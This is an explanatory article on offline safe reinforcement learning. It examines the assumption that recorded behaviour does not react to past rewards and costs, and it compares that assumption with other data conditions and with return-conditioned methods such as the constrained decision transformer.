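# Offline reinforcement learning from recorded episodes: the assumption that behaviour does not react to past rewards and costs

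## What is offline reinforcement learning from recorded episodes?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision earns a numerical reward and changes the situation in which the next one is made. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the algorithm instead has to work out a good rule for deciding from a log alone. The log records a long series of decisions already made by people or existing software, and what followed them. It might hold the treatment histories of a hospital's patients or the past runs of a robot.

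Whether such a method has a mathematical guarantee depends partly on how the log was produced. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025), which aims to keep a learned rule safe from training through to daily use, states one condition most plainly. Roughly, whoever made the recorded decisions must not have reacted to the rewards and safety costs already received. A pump that runs on a timer meets this condition, but a driver who slows down after a near miss may not.

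### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action, a reward follows, and the world moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This Markov property describes the world, not the decision-maker. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, usually by giving each available action a probability.

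If the process runs for a fixed, known number of steps, that number is called the horizon, written $H$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many papers instead let the process run indefinitely and shrink later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite, but a fixed horizon needs no discount. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out a general form in which the environment draws each reward at random from a distribution that depends on the state, the action and the next state. Two visits to the same state with the same action can therefore give different rewards.

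Safety enters through a second number. A constrained Markov decision process attaches a safety cost to each step as well as a reward, and sets a threshold for the total cost. Wachi and colleagues keep both numbers between 0 and 1 at every step and pose the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_g(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards over the $H$ steps under policy $\pi$, $J_g(\pi)$ is the expected sum of safety costs, and $b$ is the threshold. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same finite-horizon form.

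### One recorded episode

An episode is a recording of one run of fixed length, with its states, actions, rewards and safety costs in order. For example, the run might be of a hospital delivery cart steered by a remote operator. The reward measures how far the cart travels in a step, and the cost measures how close it comes to a person. A made-up episode of five steps might look like this.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Safety cost |
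|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loading bay | slow | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | corridor | fast | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | corridor | fast | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | corridor | slow | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | ward entrance | slow | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The return of the episode is the sum of its rewards, 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.0. The cost return is the sum of its safety costs, 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.0 = 1.0. Steps 2 and 3 have the same state and action, but the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.8 because somebody happened to walk out of a side door at step 3.

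Suppose the threshold is 0.7. This run exceeds it, but the policy that produced the run may still satisfy the constraint, which limits the average over episodes. If half the runs have a cost return of 1.0 and the other half 0.2, the expected cost return is 0.6, which is within the threshold. Making every run safe requires a stricter constraint. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the threshold to zero, because costs are never negative and the average can therefore be zero only if no run incurs any cost.

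### Who chose the recorded actions

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the log. Here the operator chose them, and in general nobody has written the rule down. The dataset consists of $n$ episodes, and the standard assumption is that they are independent draws from the same behaviour policy. An operator who drove differently on Tuesday because of Monday's near misses would violate this assumption. The operator does not have to perform well. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, starts from an unknown behaviour policy whose recorded episodes include both safe and unsafe ones.

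A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step to choose an action. In the table, the cart is in the corridor at steps 2, 3 and 4. A Markov operator may drive fast at step 3 and slow at step 4, either because the policy changes with the time step or because it is random, but the chance of slowing down at step 4 cannot depend on what happened at step 3. A history-dependent policy can use the whole history, which is everything recorded before the current action, including the current state. An operator who remembers where the cart has been and how fast it went, but ignores how close it came to anyone, falls between the two.

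Papers differ on what they allow the behaviour policy to depend on. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, assume that it depends only on the current state. Wachi and colleagues let it depend on the history, so they must separately specify which parts of the history may affect it.

With $x_t$ for the history at step $t$ and $\beta$ for the behaviour policy, the probability of a whole episode from a fixed starting state is a product over its steps:

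$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \beta(a_t \mid x_t)\; P(r_t, g_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is set by the operator and the second by the world. Replacing the operator with another policy changes only the first factor, which is why recordings of one policy carry any information about another.

### Why learn from a log, and why it is hard

Offline reinforcement learning is most clearly appealing where people are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, so an algorithm that learns by trial and error has to experiment on real ones, and Jiang and Xie point out that its worst decisions tend to come early, when it knows little about the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unacceptable to treat patients with a partially trained policy, whereas records of how physicians treated patients already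 exist. An algorithm takes no unsafe actions while training on records, but the policy it learns can still act unsafely once it is deployed. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies from offline safe reinforcement learning are often either unsafe or too cautious to be of much use.

A log records the consequences only of the actions that were taken, which makes a new policy hard to evaluate. In ordinary supervised learning, one can run a program on labelled examples kept out of training and count its mistakes. With a log, the direct method is to use the episodes in which the recorded actions match what the new policy would have done, but these quickly become scarce as episodes get longer. If the behaviour policy tosses a coin between two actions at each of twenty steps, any particular sequence of actions turns up about once in a million episodes ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). Jiang and Xie call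 this the curse of horizon.

There is a way round it. The million sequences may all pass through the same few states, so an algorithm can estimate the value of each action in each state, meaning the sum of rewards to expect from there on, and link the estimates together. The basic update in Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which sets the value of action $a$ in state $s$ to the reward received plus the value of the best action in the next state $s'$. (With a fixed horizon, the time step counts as part of the state.)

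The maximum causes trouble because it runs over all actions, including those that nobody ever took in state $s'$. The algorithm can only extrapolate the values of these actions from other states and actions. Suppose the operators never sent the cart from the corridor through the crowded lobby, and a neural network estimates the value of that route at 2.4, against 1.6 for driving on fast and 1.1 for driving on slowly. The lobby route's true value is 0.4. The update uses 2.4 as the corridor's value and passes the inflated figure back to the loading bay. An algorithm with access to the real cart would try the lobby once, collect 0.4 and correct its estimate. An offline algorithm can't try the route, and the log contains no data on it that could correct the error.

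*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the error in a value estimate that arises when the policy selects, at the next state, an action that is rare or missing in the data. Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse because it tends to pick estimates that are too high. With safety costs, the danger is an estimate that is too low, because it makes an untried action look safe.

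Early experiments support this. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, with data from a single behaviour policy, the widely used algorithms did badly, and even the methods then available for fixed datasets failed to beat that policy. The methods have changed a good deal since, but Murphy, writing in December 2025, still names the need to generalise beyond the data, to states that the policy may never have seen, as the main bottleneck.

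Unfamiliar states are a problem even for a learner that estimates no values. Levine and colleagues give an example, based on earlier work on imitation, in which the learner is given the optimal action for every state in the log and only has to copy it. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the log. For an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes is of order $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead the policy into states that are not in the log, where the error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer applies and further mistakes follow. If the learner could run its own policy and ask for labels in the states it reaches, which the offline setting does not allow, the bound would drop to order $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

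Most methods belong to one of three families. Imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state, which works if the operator was an expert and otherwise reproduces the operator's faults. Value learning with pessimism estimates the values of actions but lowers the estimates for actions that the log does not support, or keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Return conditioning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the history and the return that the episode went on to reach, then gives the model the desired return at run time.

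### Conditional independence

The condition on the behaviour policy is a statement of conditional independence, which is easiest to see in an example outside reinforcement learning. Ana and Ben take the same train to work, and it runs late one day in five. Each of them is late for work with probability 0.9 when the train is late and 0.1 when it isn't. Nothing else connects their lateness.

Over all days, Ben is late 26% of the time. On the days when Ana is late he is late about 65% of the time, since her lateness is evidence about the train. Now take someone who already knows that the train was late. For that person Ben's chance is 90%, and the news that Ana came in late leaves it at 90%. Ana's lateness and Ben's are dependent, but they are independent given the train:

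$$P(\text{Ben late} \mid \text{Ana late}, \text{train}) = P(\text{Ben late} \mid \text{train}).$$

In the recorded episodes, the past states and actions correspond to the train, the past rewards and costs to Ana, and the operator's next action to Ben. A correlation between costs and later caution is therefore weak evidence that the operator reacts to costs. A crowded corridor causes both more near misses and slower driving, so the two will be correlated in the log even if the operator never notices a near miss. If the recorded state includes the crowding, this correlation disappears once the states are given. Some of it remains if near misses also frighten the operator into slowing down.

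Conditioning can also make independent quantities dependent. Two dice rolls are independent, but if their sum is known to be seven, the first roll determines the second. The return of an episode is also a sum, in this case of rewards. In the cart's run, the rewards from the first three steps add up to 2.2, so if the return is known to be 3.0, the rewards from the last two steps must add up to 0.8.

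## What exactly does the assumption say, and who makes it?

From the history that the behaviour policy may use, Wachi and colleagues exclude the past rewards and costs. Given the past states and actions, the distribution of the next action must not depend on the past rewards. The paper's appendix treats the reward as a list of numbers with the safety cost as its second entry, so "rewards" covers costs as well. At every step $t$, and for every history that can occur, reward-independent behaviour means

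$$\beta(a_t \mid s_1,a_1,r_1,g_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1},g_{t-1},s_t) = \beta(a_t \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t).$$

The left side is the probability of an action given the full record up to that point, and the right side is its probability given the same record without the rewards and costs.

The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it later that year. The abstract of the conference version describes the same method and the same analysis of target and actual returns. It does not indicate that the condition changed, but an abstract would probably omit such a change.

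### What the operator may and may not do

Go back to the hospital cart and suppose that the operator always drives fast down the corridor at step 3. A near miss happens on one such step in four. After a near miss the operator slows down at step 4 with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.3. Someone who knows only the past states and actions would put the chance of slowing down at

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45.$$

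Someone who also knows the cost at step 3 would say 0.9 or 0.3. The condition requires all three numbers to be equal, so this operator violates it.

The assumption still allows the operator to slow down because the corridor is crowded (if the state includes the crowding), because the cart has gone fast for two steps running, or because the cart passed the kitchen earlier. It also allows random or bad choices. A Markov policy satisfies it automatically.

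The episodes can also come from more than one person. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether a bold or a cautious operator drives, and both look only at the current state. A long stretch of fast driving makes it more likely that the bold operator is driving, so past actions help to predict the next one. Past costs don't improve the prediction, because once the states and actions are known, the costs depend on the corridor, not on the driver. The combined log therefore meets the condition, even though neither operator's Markov policy describes it.

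Under the condition, the operator may not slow down because costs have mounted, hurry after a poor reward, or relax once the run has earned enough. Some of these reactions are sensible. For example, an operator with a cap on the total cost of each run has good reason to drive more carefully when 0.1 remains under the cap than when 0.6 remains, even at the same spot in the same corridor. This condition therefore excludes some of the most safety-conscious behaviour that a log could contain.

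The assumption applies only to the log. The learned policy can react to past rewards and costs, and a return-conditioned policy generally has to. For example, if its target cost return is 1.0, it should act differently after using up 0.9 than after using up 0.2. When costs are noisy, recordings of such a policy will usually violate the assumption, so an engineer who retrained on them could not rely on the same theorem.

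### When rewards and costs have no noise

If the state and action determine the reward and cost exactly, so that $r_t = \rho(s_t,a_t)$ and $g_t = \kappa(s_t,a_t)$ for some functions $\rho$ and $\kappa$, then the past states and actions determine every past reward and cost. An operator who slows down once the total cost passes 0.7 is therefore slowing down after certain sequences of states and actions. The condition allows behaviour to depend on those sequences, so every behaviour policy satisfies it in this case.

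The argument also covers rewards that depend on the next state, as in Murphy's general form. The history at step $t$ includes the current state $s_t$, which is the next state for step $t-1$, so it still contains everything that past rewards depend on.

This is one reason a paper may never mention the condition. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), for instance, studies return-conditioned policies but defines the reward as a function of the state, the action and the time step, so reward-independent behaviour holds whatever the behaviour policy does. Wachi and colleagues also drop the condition in a corollary where the small noise they otherwise allow around the usual reward is zero.

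Whether a cost counts as noisy depends on what the log includes in the state. Suppose the hospital fits the cart with a camera, and the state at step 4 is now "corridor, person close by" after a near miss and "corridor, clear" otherwise. That state determines the cost of driving fast at step 3, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The operator who slows down with probability 0.9 or 0.3 drives as before, but now meets the condition.

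But the camera only moves the randomness from the cost to the next state, so the corridor is no more predictable than before. Wachi and colleagues separately assume a near-deterministic environment, in which the state and action almost determine the next state, and determine the reward up to small noise. The corridor has a near miss one time in four, so it violates this assumption with or without the camera. Adding the running total of costs to the state has the same problem, because a noisy cost then makes the next state noisy.

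So within their theorem, the condition mostly concerns reactions to small fluctuations. This may be a mild demand if the operator responds gradually, but a rule with a cut-off can turn a small fluctuation into a large change of behaviour. If the operator stops the cart whenever the total cost exceeds 0.7, then total costs of 0.69 and 0.71 lead to different actions, and so to very different returns.

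### What other papers ask of the data

It would be a mistake to think that offline reinforcement learning as a whole rests on reward-independent behaviour. Some of its best-known guarantees hold for operators who react to anything they have seen. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, ask only for what they call compliance: the data must come from the decision process that the learner is trying to solve. With $i$ for the number of the episode, the condition is

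$$\Pr(r_t^i = r',\, s_{t+1}^i = s' \mid \text{earlier data},\, s_t^i,\, a_t^i) = P(r', s' \mid s_t^i, a_t^i).$$

"Earlier data" means the states, actions, rewards and next states at step $t$ in the episodes before $i$. The equation does not restrict how the operator chose $a_t^i$ based on the past. Jin and colleagues allow the choice to be adaptive or even adversarial. For example, an experimenter may keep improving the behaviour policy with an online learning algorithm.

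So little can be enough because a value-learning method uses the log to estimate what reward and next state tend to follow a given action in a given state. A nervous operator changes how often and when "corridor, fast" appears in the log, but a near miss still follows it one time in four.

Suppose also that the method splits independent episodes into single steps and shuffles them, so it never pairs a cost with the next action. Steps from the operator who slows down with probability 0.9 or 0.3 then look the same, on average, as steps from one who slows down with probability 0.45 regardless.

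Compliance can still fail, for example if the hospital deletes every run that ended in a collision. The remaining log then makes fast driving look safer than it is, and the equation no longer holds. The nervous operator's behaviour, however, does not violate the equation.

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) states a similar condition for single records, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The state and action in a record may depend in any way on the records collected before it, including those from the same episode. Only the reward and the next state must come from the environment's distributions.

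*On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) makes the stricter assumption that each episode has its own behaviour policy, which the experimenter may choose based on all earlier episodes. The strictest assumption, made in Jiang and Xie's survey, is that a single Markov behaviour policy generated the whole log. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* also uses data from one policy.

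The table below is ordered roughly from strict to lax. "Suboptimality" is how far the learned policy's expected return falls below that of the best policy, or of another good policy chosen for comparison.

| Assumption about the data | May the operator react to costs earlier in the same episode? | May the operator react to costs in earlier episodes? | What is proved under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Markov behaviour policy, independent episodes | No | No | *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*: an upper bound on suboptimality for a cautious form of value iteration |
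| Reward-independent behaviour, independent episodes | No, unless past states and actions fix the costs | No | Wachi and colleagues: a return-conditioned policy's expected return and cost return come close to the target, if the environment is near-deterministic and the data cover the target |
| A different policy for each episode, chosen from earlier episodes | No | Yes | Nguyen-Tang and Arora: suboptimality bounds for three types of algorithm, with a main term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ episodes |
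| Data points chosen by any rule that uses past data | Yes | Yes | Jin and colleagues: a suboptimality bound with no assumption that the data cover enough. Zanette and colleagues: a suboptimality bound that matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors |

The rows are only roughly ordered because neither of the two middle assumptions implies the other. An operator who drives differently on Tuesday because of Monday's near misses satisfies the assumption in the third row but not the one in the second. An operator who remembers the route taken so far but ignores costs satisfies the second but not the third, because Nguyen-Tang and Arora's policies depend only on the current state and the time step.

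For the same reason, their condition is narrower than it may appear. In a footnote they call it essentially the same as the conditions of Jin and colleagues and of Zanette and colleagues. That is fair for learning between episodes, but the conditions differ within an episode, where the operator who slows down after a near miss satisfies the other two but not theirs.

The bottom row does not make the second row obsolete either. Its two papers analyse value learning with pessimism. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step of value iteration. They show that for linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, no method can do better by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

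Zanette and colleagues split the work in two. A "critic" looks for the lowest value that a policy could plausibly have, given the data, and an "actor" then improves the policy against that low estimate:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}(\pi)} V_M^{\pi}(s_1),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(\pi)$ is a set of decision processes that remain plausible in view of the data, and $V_M^{\pi}(s_1)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from the first state if $M$ is the true one. They pay for the freedom in data collection with assumptions about the values, which must be linear in known features and must stay close to linear when the algorithm updates them.

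Both papers deal with a single reward and set no threshold for safety costs. Wachi and colleagues instead study return conditioning, and their result concerns how close the policy comes to its target. They need behaviour to be independent of rewards to control how noisy rewards affect that result. A proof for value learning can't replace their result, no matter how little it requires of the operator.

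### Sequential ignorability

Causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions from data, has a condition that is easy to confuse with reward-independent behaviour. It goes by the name of sequential ignorability, or "no unmeasured confounding". Write $Y(a_t,\dots,a_H)$ for the later outcomes that would follow if someone set the actions from step $t$ onwards to $a_t,\dots,a_H$. Given the recorded history, the action actually taken at step $t$ must be independent of these potential outcomes:

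$$A_t \perp\!\!\!\perp Y(a_t,\dots,a_H) \mid x_t.$$

The capital $A_t$ is the action the operator actually took, and the symbol after it means "is independent of". The history $x_t$ includes past rewards and costs.

A doctor who raises the dose after a bad blood test satisfies sequential ignorability if the test result is in the record. The analyst can then compare patients with the same result who received different doses. The condition fails if the doctor raises the dose because the patient looks ill and doesn't write that down. Sicker patients then get more of the drug for a reason missing from the data, and the drug may appear to do harm when it helps. A trial that assigns treatments at random satisfies the condition by design, even if the probabilities depend on how each patient responded earlier.

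Neither condition implies the other. The operator who slows down after a recorded near miss satisfies sequential ignorability but violates reward-independent behaviour. Now suppose the operator slows down for one step whenever there are footsteps behind the side door. The log doesn't record sound, and footsteps at one step don't help to predict footsteps at the next. Past costs then don't help to predict the operator's next action, so the behaviour is reward-independent. But sequential ignorability fails, and fast driving looks safer in the log than it is, because the operator drove fast mostly when nobody was coming.

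Wachi and colleagues also rule out a hidden cause that influences both the operator and the outcomes. They do this by defining a decision process in which the reward, the cost and the next state depend only on the recorded state and action, not through the assumption of reward-independent behaviour. The compliance assumption used by Jin and colleagues has much the same effect.

Some hidden causes break both conditions. For example, the floor may be wet for a whole run without the log recording it. The cart skids, which raises costs, and the operator slows down because of the water. Past costs then predict slower driving even if the operator has never looked at a cost.

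## Why does a guarantee for return-conditioned policies need the assumption?

A return-conditioned policy imitates the recorded episodes that reached its target return. When costs are noisy, two episodes with the same states and actions can have slightly different cumulative costs, and the policy needs examples of how to reach the target from either one. If the operator reacts to the difference, the recordings may contain examples for only one of them. Wachi and colleagues assume reward-independent behaviour to rule out these gaps.

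### Return conditioning

Training is ordinary supervised learning, with every recorded step as an example. In the cart's run, the example for step 4 has as input the history up to that point plus the pair (3.0, 1.0), the return and cost return of the whole run. Its label is the recorded action, "slow". With $z^{(i)}$ for the pair of totals in episode $i$, Wachi and colleagues minimise

$$-\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln p_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid x_t^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\big) + \Phi(\theta).$$

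Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the recorded action, and $\Phi$ is a penalty on the parameters. Training takes no maximum over actions, so it never relies on the estimated value of an action that nobody took. Even a poor episode is useful, because it is an example of how to get a poor return.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training recovers the action probabilities of the behaviour policy among the episodes that ended at $z$. By Bayes' rule these are

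$$\beta_z(a \mid x) = \beta(a \mid x)\,\frac{f(z \mid x, a)}{f(z \mid x)},$$

where $f(z \mid x)$ is the probability density with which the behaviour policy's episodes end at $z$ after history $x$, and $f(z \mid x,a)$ is the same density once action $a$ has followed. The fraction is above 1 for actions that led to the target more often than average.

Suppose the operator drives fast at the start of 60% of runs. Fast starts reach the target 30% of the time and slow starts 10% of the time, so 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22% of all runs reach it. The return-conditioned policy then starts fast with probability (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.22, or about 0.82.

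The formula also shows how the learned policy can react to costs that the operator ignored. Under reward-independent behaviour, past costs affect the two densities but not $\beta(a \mid x)$, because they determine how much of the target remains.

This approach requires less of the neural network than Q-learning does. Q-learning repeatedly updates its value estimates, and its convergence guarantees require a network that can represent the result of every update. This property, Bellman completeness, can fail even if the network can represent the correct values, and a larger network doesn't always restore it. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs deterministic problems with a simple best policy and simple values but a jagged reward function. A single update from all-zero estimates produces the reward function, so a Q-network with one hidden layer needs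 more units as the number of states grows. A return-conditioned policy needs only a constant number of units, provided the log contains an optimal run.

Return conditioning cannot reliably combine parts of different episodes. Suppose every run from the loading bay reaches the corridor and then turns the wrong way, while runs from the pharmacy pass through the same corridor and finish at the ward. A value-learning method can infer that a cart from the loading bay should finish like the pharmacy runs. A return-conditioned method has no high-return run from the loading bay to imitate. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the environment is deterministic and the log contains every action in every state. A useful guarantee for these policies therefore concerns how close they come to the target return, not whether that target is the best possible.

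### The constrained decision transformer

The best-known return-conditioned method is the decision transformer, which predicts actions with the kind of neural network used in large language models. Its input is a sequence of remaining returns, states and actions from the most recent steps. The conditioning seems to matter more than the network. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network with the same conditioning matches the decision transformer on most of a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks.

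Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining cost return to the input. At the start of an episode, the user sets a target return $R_1$ and a target cost return $G_1$. After each step the program subtracts what the policy has just received:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t - g_t.$$

If the policy's input also contains the whole history, conditioning on the remaining totals is equivalent to conditioning on the totals for the episode, because either can be computed from the other using the past rewards and costs.

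With a target return of 3.0 and a target cost of 1.0, the first three steps of the cart's run would leave a return of 0.8 still to earn and a cost of 0.1 still allowed. From then on, the policy imitates episodes that finished with almost no further cost.

Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost target to the decision transformer was rarely enough to keep costs below the limit, so they also changed the training. Their policy outputs a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action, and the loss favours a wider distribution. They argue that predicting a single action is more likely to produce systematic errors, which can take the policy further and further from the data.

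The training program also handles targets that no recorded episode reached. A user might request a return of 4.5 at a cost of 0.3 when the best recorded run within that cost has a return of 3.2 and a cost of 0.2. The program copies this run, adds 1.3 to the remaining return and 0.1 to the remaining cost at every step, and puts the copy in the dataset. The policy learns from such copies to respond to an impossible request with the best safe run, giving up return rather than exceeding the cost limit. In experiments without these copies, raising the target return eventually pushed the cost over the limit.

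The copies are labelled with totals that the original runs never reached, so the Bayes formula no longer describes the training data exactly. Wachi and colleagues' theorem applies to training on true totals. It also assumes that the policy receives the whole history, whereas practical versions receive only the most recent steps.

Liu and colleagues warn that a few lucky episodes, in which a poor policy gets high returns and low costs, can harm the copying step, so they filter out these outliers. Luck is a problem for return conditioning in general, even with unlimited data.

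### Chance and the target return

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a one-step example. With a chance of 0.1 in their formulas, a safe action always pays 0.9, while a gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. If the target is 1, the policy will never choose the safe action:

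$$\beta_{1}(\text{safe}) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.$$

Every recorded episode with a return of 1 began with the gamble, so the policy always gambles. Those episodes reached 1 by luck, which the policy can't reproduce by copying their actions. Its average return is therefore 0.1, when it could have been 0.9.

A target of 0.9 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no target does. In another example from the same paper, again with 0.1 for the small probability, a good action gives a return of 1 nine times in ten, a bad action gives a return of 1 one time in ten, and otherwise the return is 0. The operator chooses the good action only 10% of the time, so a return of 1 follows the good action in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of episodes and the bad action in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. With a target of 1, the policy therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in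 the data is 0, and using it as the target gives a much worse policy.

Costs have the same problem. In the corridor, a low target cost selects the fast runs in which nobody walked out of the side door. The policy copies the speed but still meets people at the usual rate.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that, even with unlimited data and model capacity, return-conditioned policies can reliably reach only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used for evaluation. In the gambling example, the criterion is a return of exactly 1 and the objective is the average return. When the two agree, it finds that imitating success is a cautious way to improve on the behaviour policy.

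A positive result therefore needs some limit on chance. For a single reward, Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues has three conditions:

- The behaviour policy reaches the target return $R$ with probability at least $\alpha$ from the initial state.
- At every step, the reward and next state equal their usual values for the state and action, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as in the subtraction rule above.

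Under these conditions,

$$R - J_r(\beta_R) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

For example, with five steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and a return coverage of 0.1, the expected return falls short of the target by at most 0.001 × 12 × 25 = 0.3. In the gambling example, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2. No reward there exceeds 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such cases are unavoidable, because no bound of this form can be tighter by more than a constant factor.

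*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* drops the subtraction rule. At each step, its policy uses the highest remaining return that the behaviour policy can reach from the current state. The resulting policy provably does at least as well as any policy that follows the rule, and it can combine parts of different episodes. This is useful for maximising a single reward, but a cap on total cost still requires some record of the cost already incurred in the episode.

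Theorem 1 doesn't require reward-independent behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues let the state contain any part of the history, including past rewards, so the operator may react to them. But under the theorem's assumptions, past states and actions almost always determine those rewards anyway. For the rare exceptions, the proof assumes the largest possible error.

However, the theorem is of little use for continuous costs. If a cost can take any value between 0 and 1, the probability of ending at exactly 0.75 is usually zero, which makes $\alpha$ zero and the bound infinite. Wachi and colleagues replace this probability with a density and allow small noise around the usual reward and cost. They need the assumption about the operator because of that noise.

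### The bound for noisy costs

Theorem 5 of Wachi and colleagues bounds the gap between the target and what the policy $\beta_z$ achieves on average:

$$\|J(\beta_z) - z\|_\infty \le \frac{2\bar C_z\,(H^2\epsilon + \delta) + H^2 c_z(\delta)}{\eta_z}.$$

The left side is the larger of two gaps, one between expected return and target return and the other between expected cost return and target cost return. The right side contains these quantities:

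- $\delta$ is the size of the ordinary noise. The reward and the cost normally stay within $\delta$ of their usual values for the state and action.
- $\epsilon$ limits the exceptions. It is the sum of a bound on the probability of an unusual next state and a bound on the density of rewards and costs outside the $\delta$ range. Because rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the density bound also limits their probability.
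- $\eta_z$ is the return coverage, the density $f(z \mid s_1)$ with which the behaviour policy reaches the target from the start.
- $C_z$ is the highest value of $f(z \mid x)$ after any history, and $\bar C_z$ is the larger of $C_z$ and 1.
- $c_z(\delta)$ is the most that this density can change, after any history, if each part of the target moves by up to $2\delta$.

The bound is small if surprises are rare, noise is small, the density is smooth around the target and the log covers the target well. When moving the target by some distance changes the density by at most $K$ times that distance, Wachi and colleagues derive the simpler bound

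$$\frac{2(K+1)}{\eta_z}\left\{H^2(\epsilon + \delta) + \delta\right\}.$$

In that case, the part of the error due to noise shrinks in proportion to $\delta$.

This newer theorem complements the older one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. If the behaviour policy has a positive probability of reaching exactly $z$, the density at $z$ is infinite, so the newer bound is useless. For instance, only the older theorem applies when the number of actions is finite and the environment is deterministic.

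### Where the proof uses the assumption

The proof follows the error from one step to the next. After history $x_t$, let $V(x_t)$ be the rewards and costs that $\beta_z$ will collect on average from there on. Let $\hat V(x_t)$ be what it should collect, which is the target minus the amounts already received. The proof multiplies the gap between them by the density of the target:

$$\phi(x_t) = f(z \mid x_t)\,\|V(x_t) - \hat V(x_t)\|_\infty.$$

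At the start of the episode, this weighted error equals $\eta_z$ times the gap in the theorem, so dividing a bound on $\phi(s_1)$ by $\eta_z$ gives the result.

The gap at step $t$ is at most the average gap at step $t+1$, if $\beta_z$ chooses the action. The weight is useful here because it cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

$$f(z \mid x_t)\,\beta_z(a_t \mid x_t) = f(z \mid x_t, a_t)\,\beta(a_t \mid x_t).$$

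The proof can now average over the operator's actions, whose properties are known, but the weight has become $f(z \mid x_t, a_t)$. Repeating the argument at the next step requires the weight $f(z \mid x_{t+1})$, which also depends on the reward and cost just received.

The weight $f(z \mid x_t,a_t)$ is an average of $f(z \mid x_{t+1})$ over the possible rewards, costs and next states. Replacing one with the other is safe only if the noise in the reward and cost has little effect on the chance of reaching the target. Lemma 5 uses the assumption of reward-independent behaviour to show that this effect is small.

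Take two histories with the same states and actions but different rewards and costs at step $t$. Write $q$ for the reward and cost in the history $x_{t+1}$, and $q'$ for those in the other history, $x'_{t+1}$. The operator ignores the difference, and the environment depends only on the state and action. The rest of the episode therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and the totals differ only by a shift:

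$$f(z \mid x'_{t+1}) = f(z - q' + q \mid x_{t+1}).$$

For example, the density of a total cost of 1.00 after a cost of 0.51 equals the density of a total cost of 0.99 after a cost of 0.50. Ordinary noise keeps both $q$ and $q'$ within $\delta$ of the usual values, so the shift is at most $2\delta$. By definition, such a shift changes the density at the target by at most $c_z(\delta)$.

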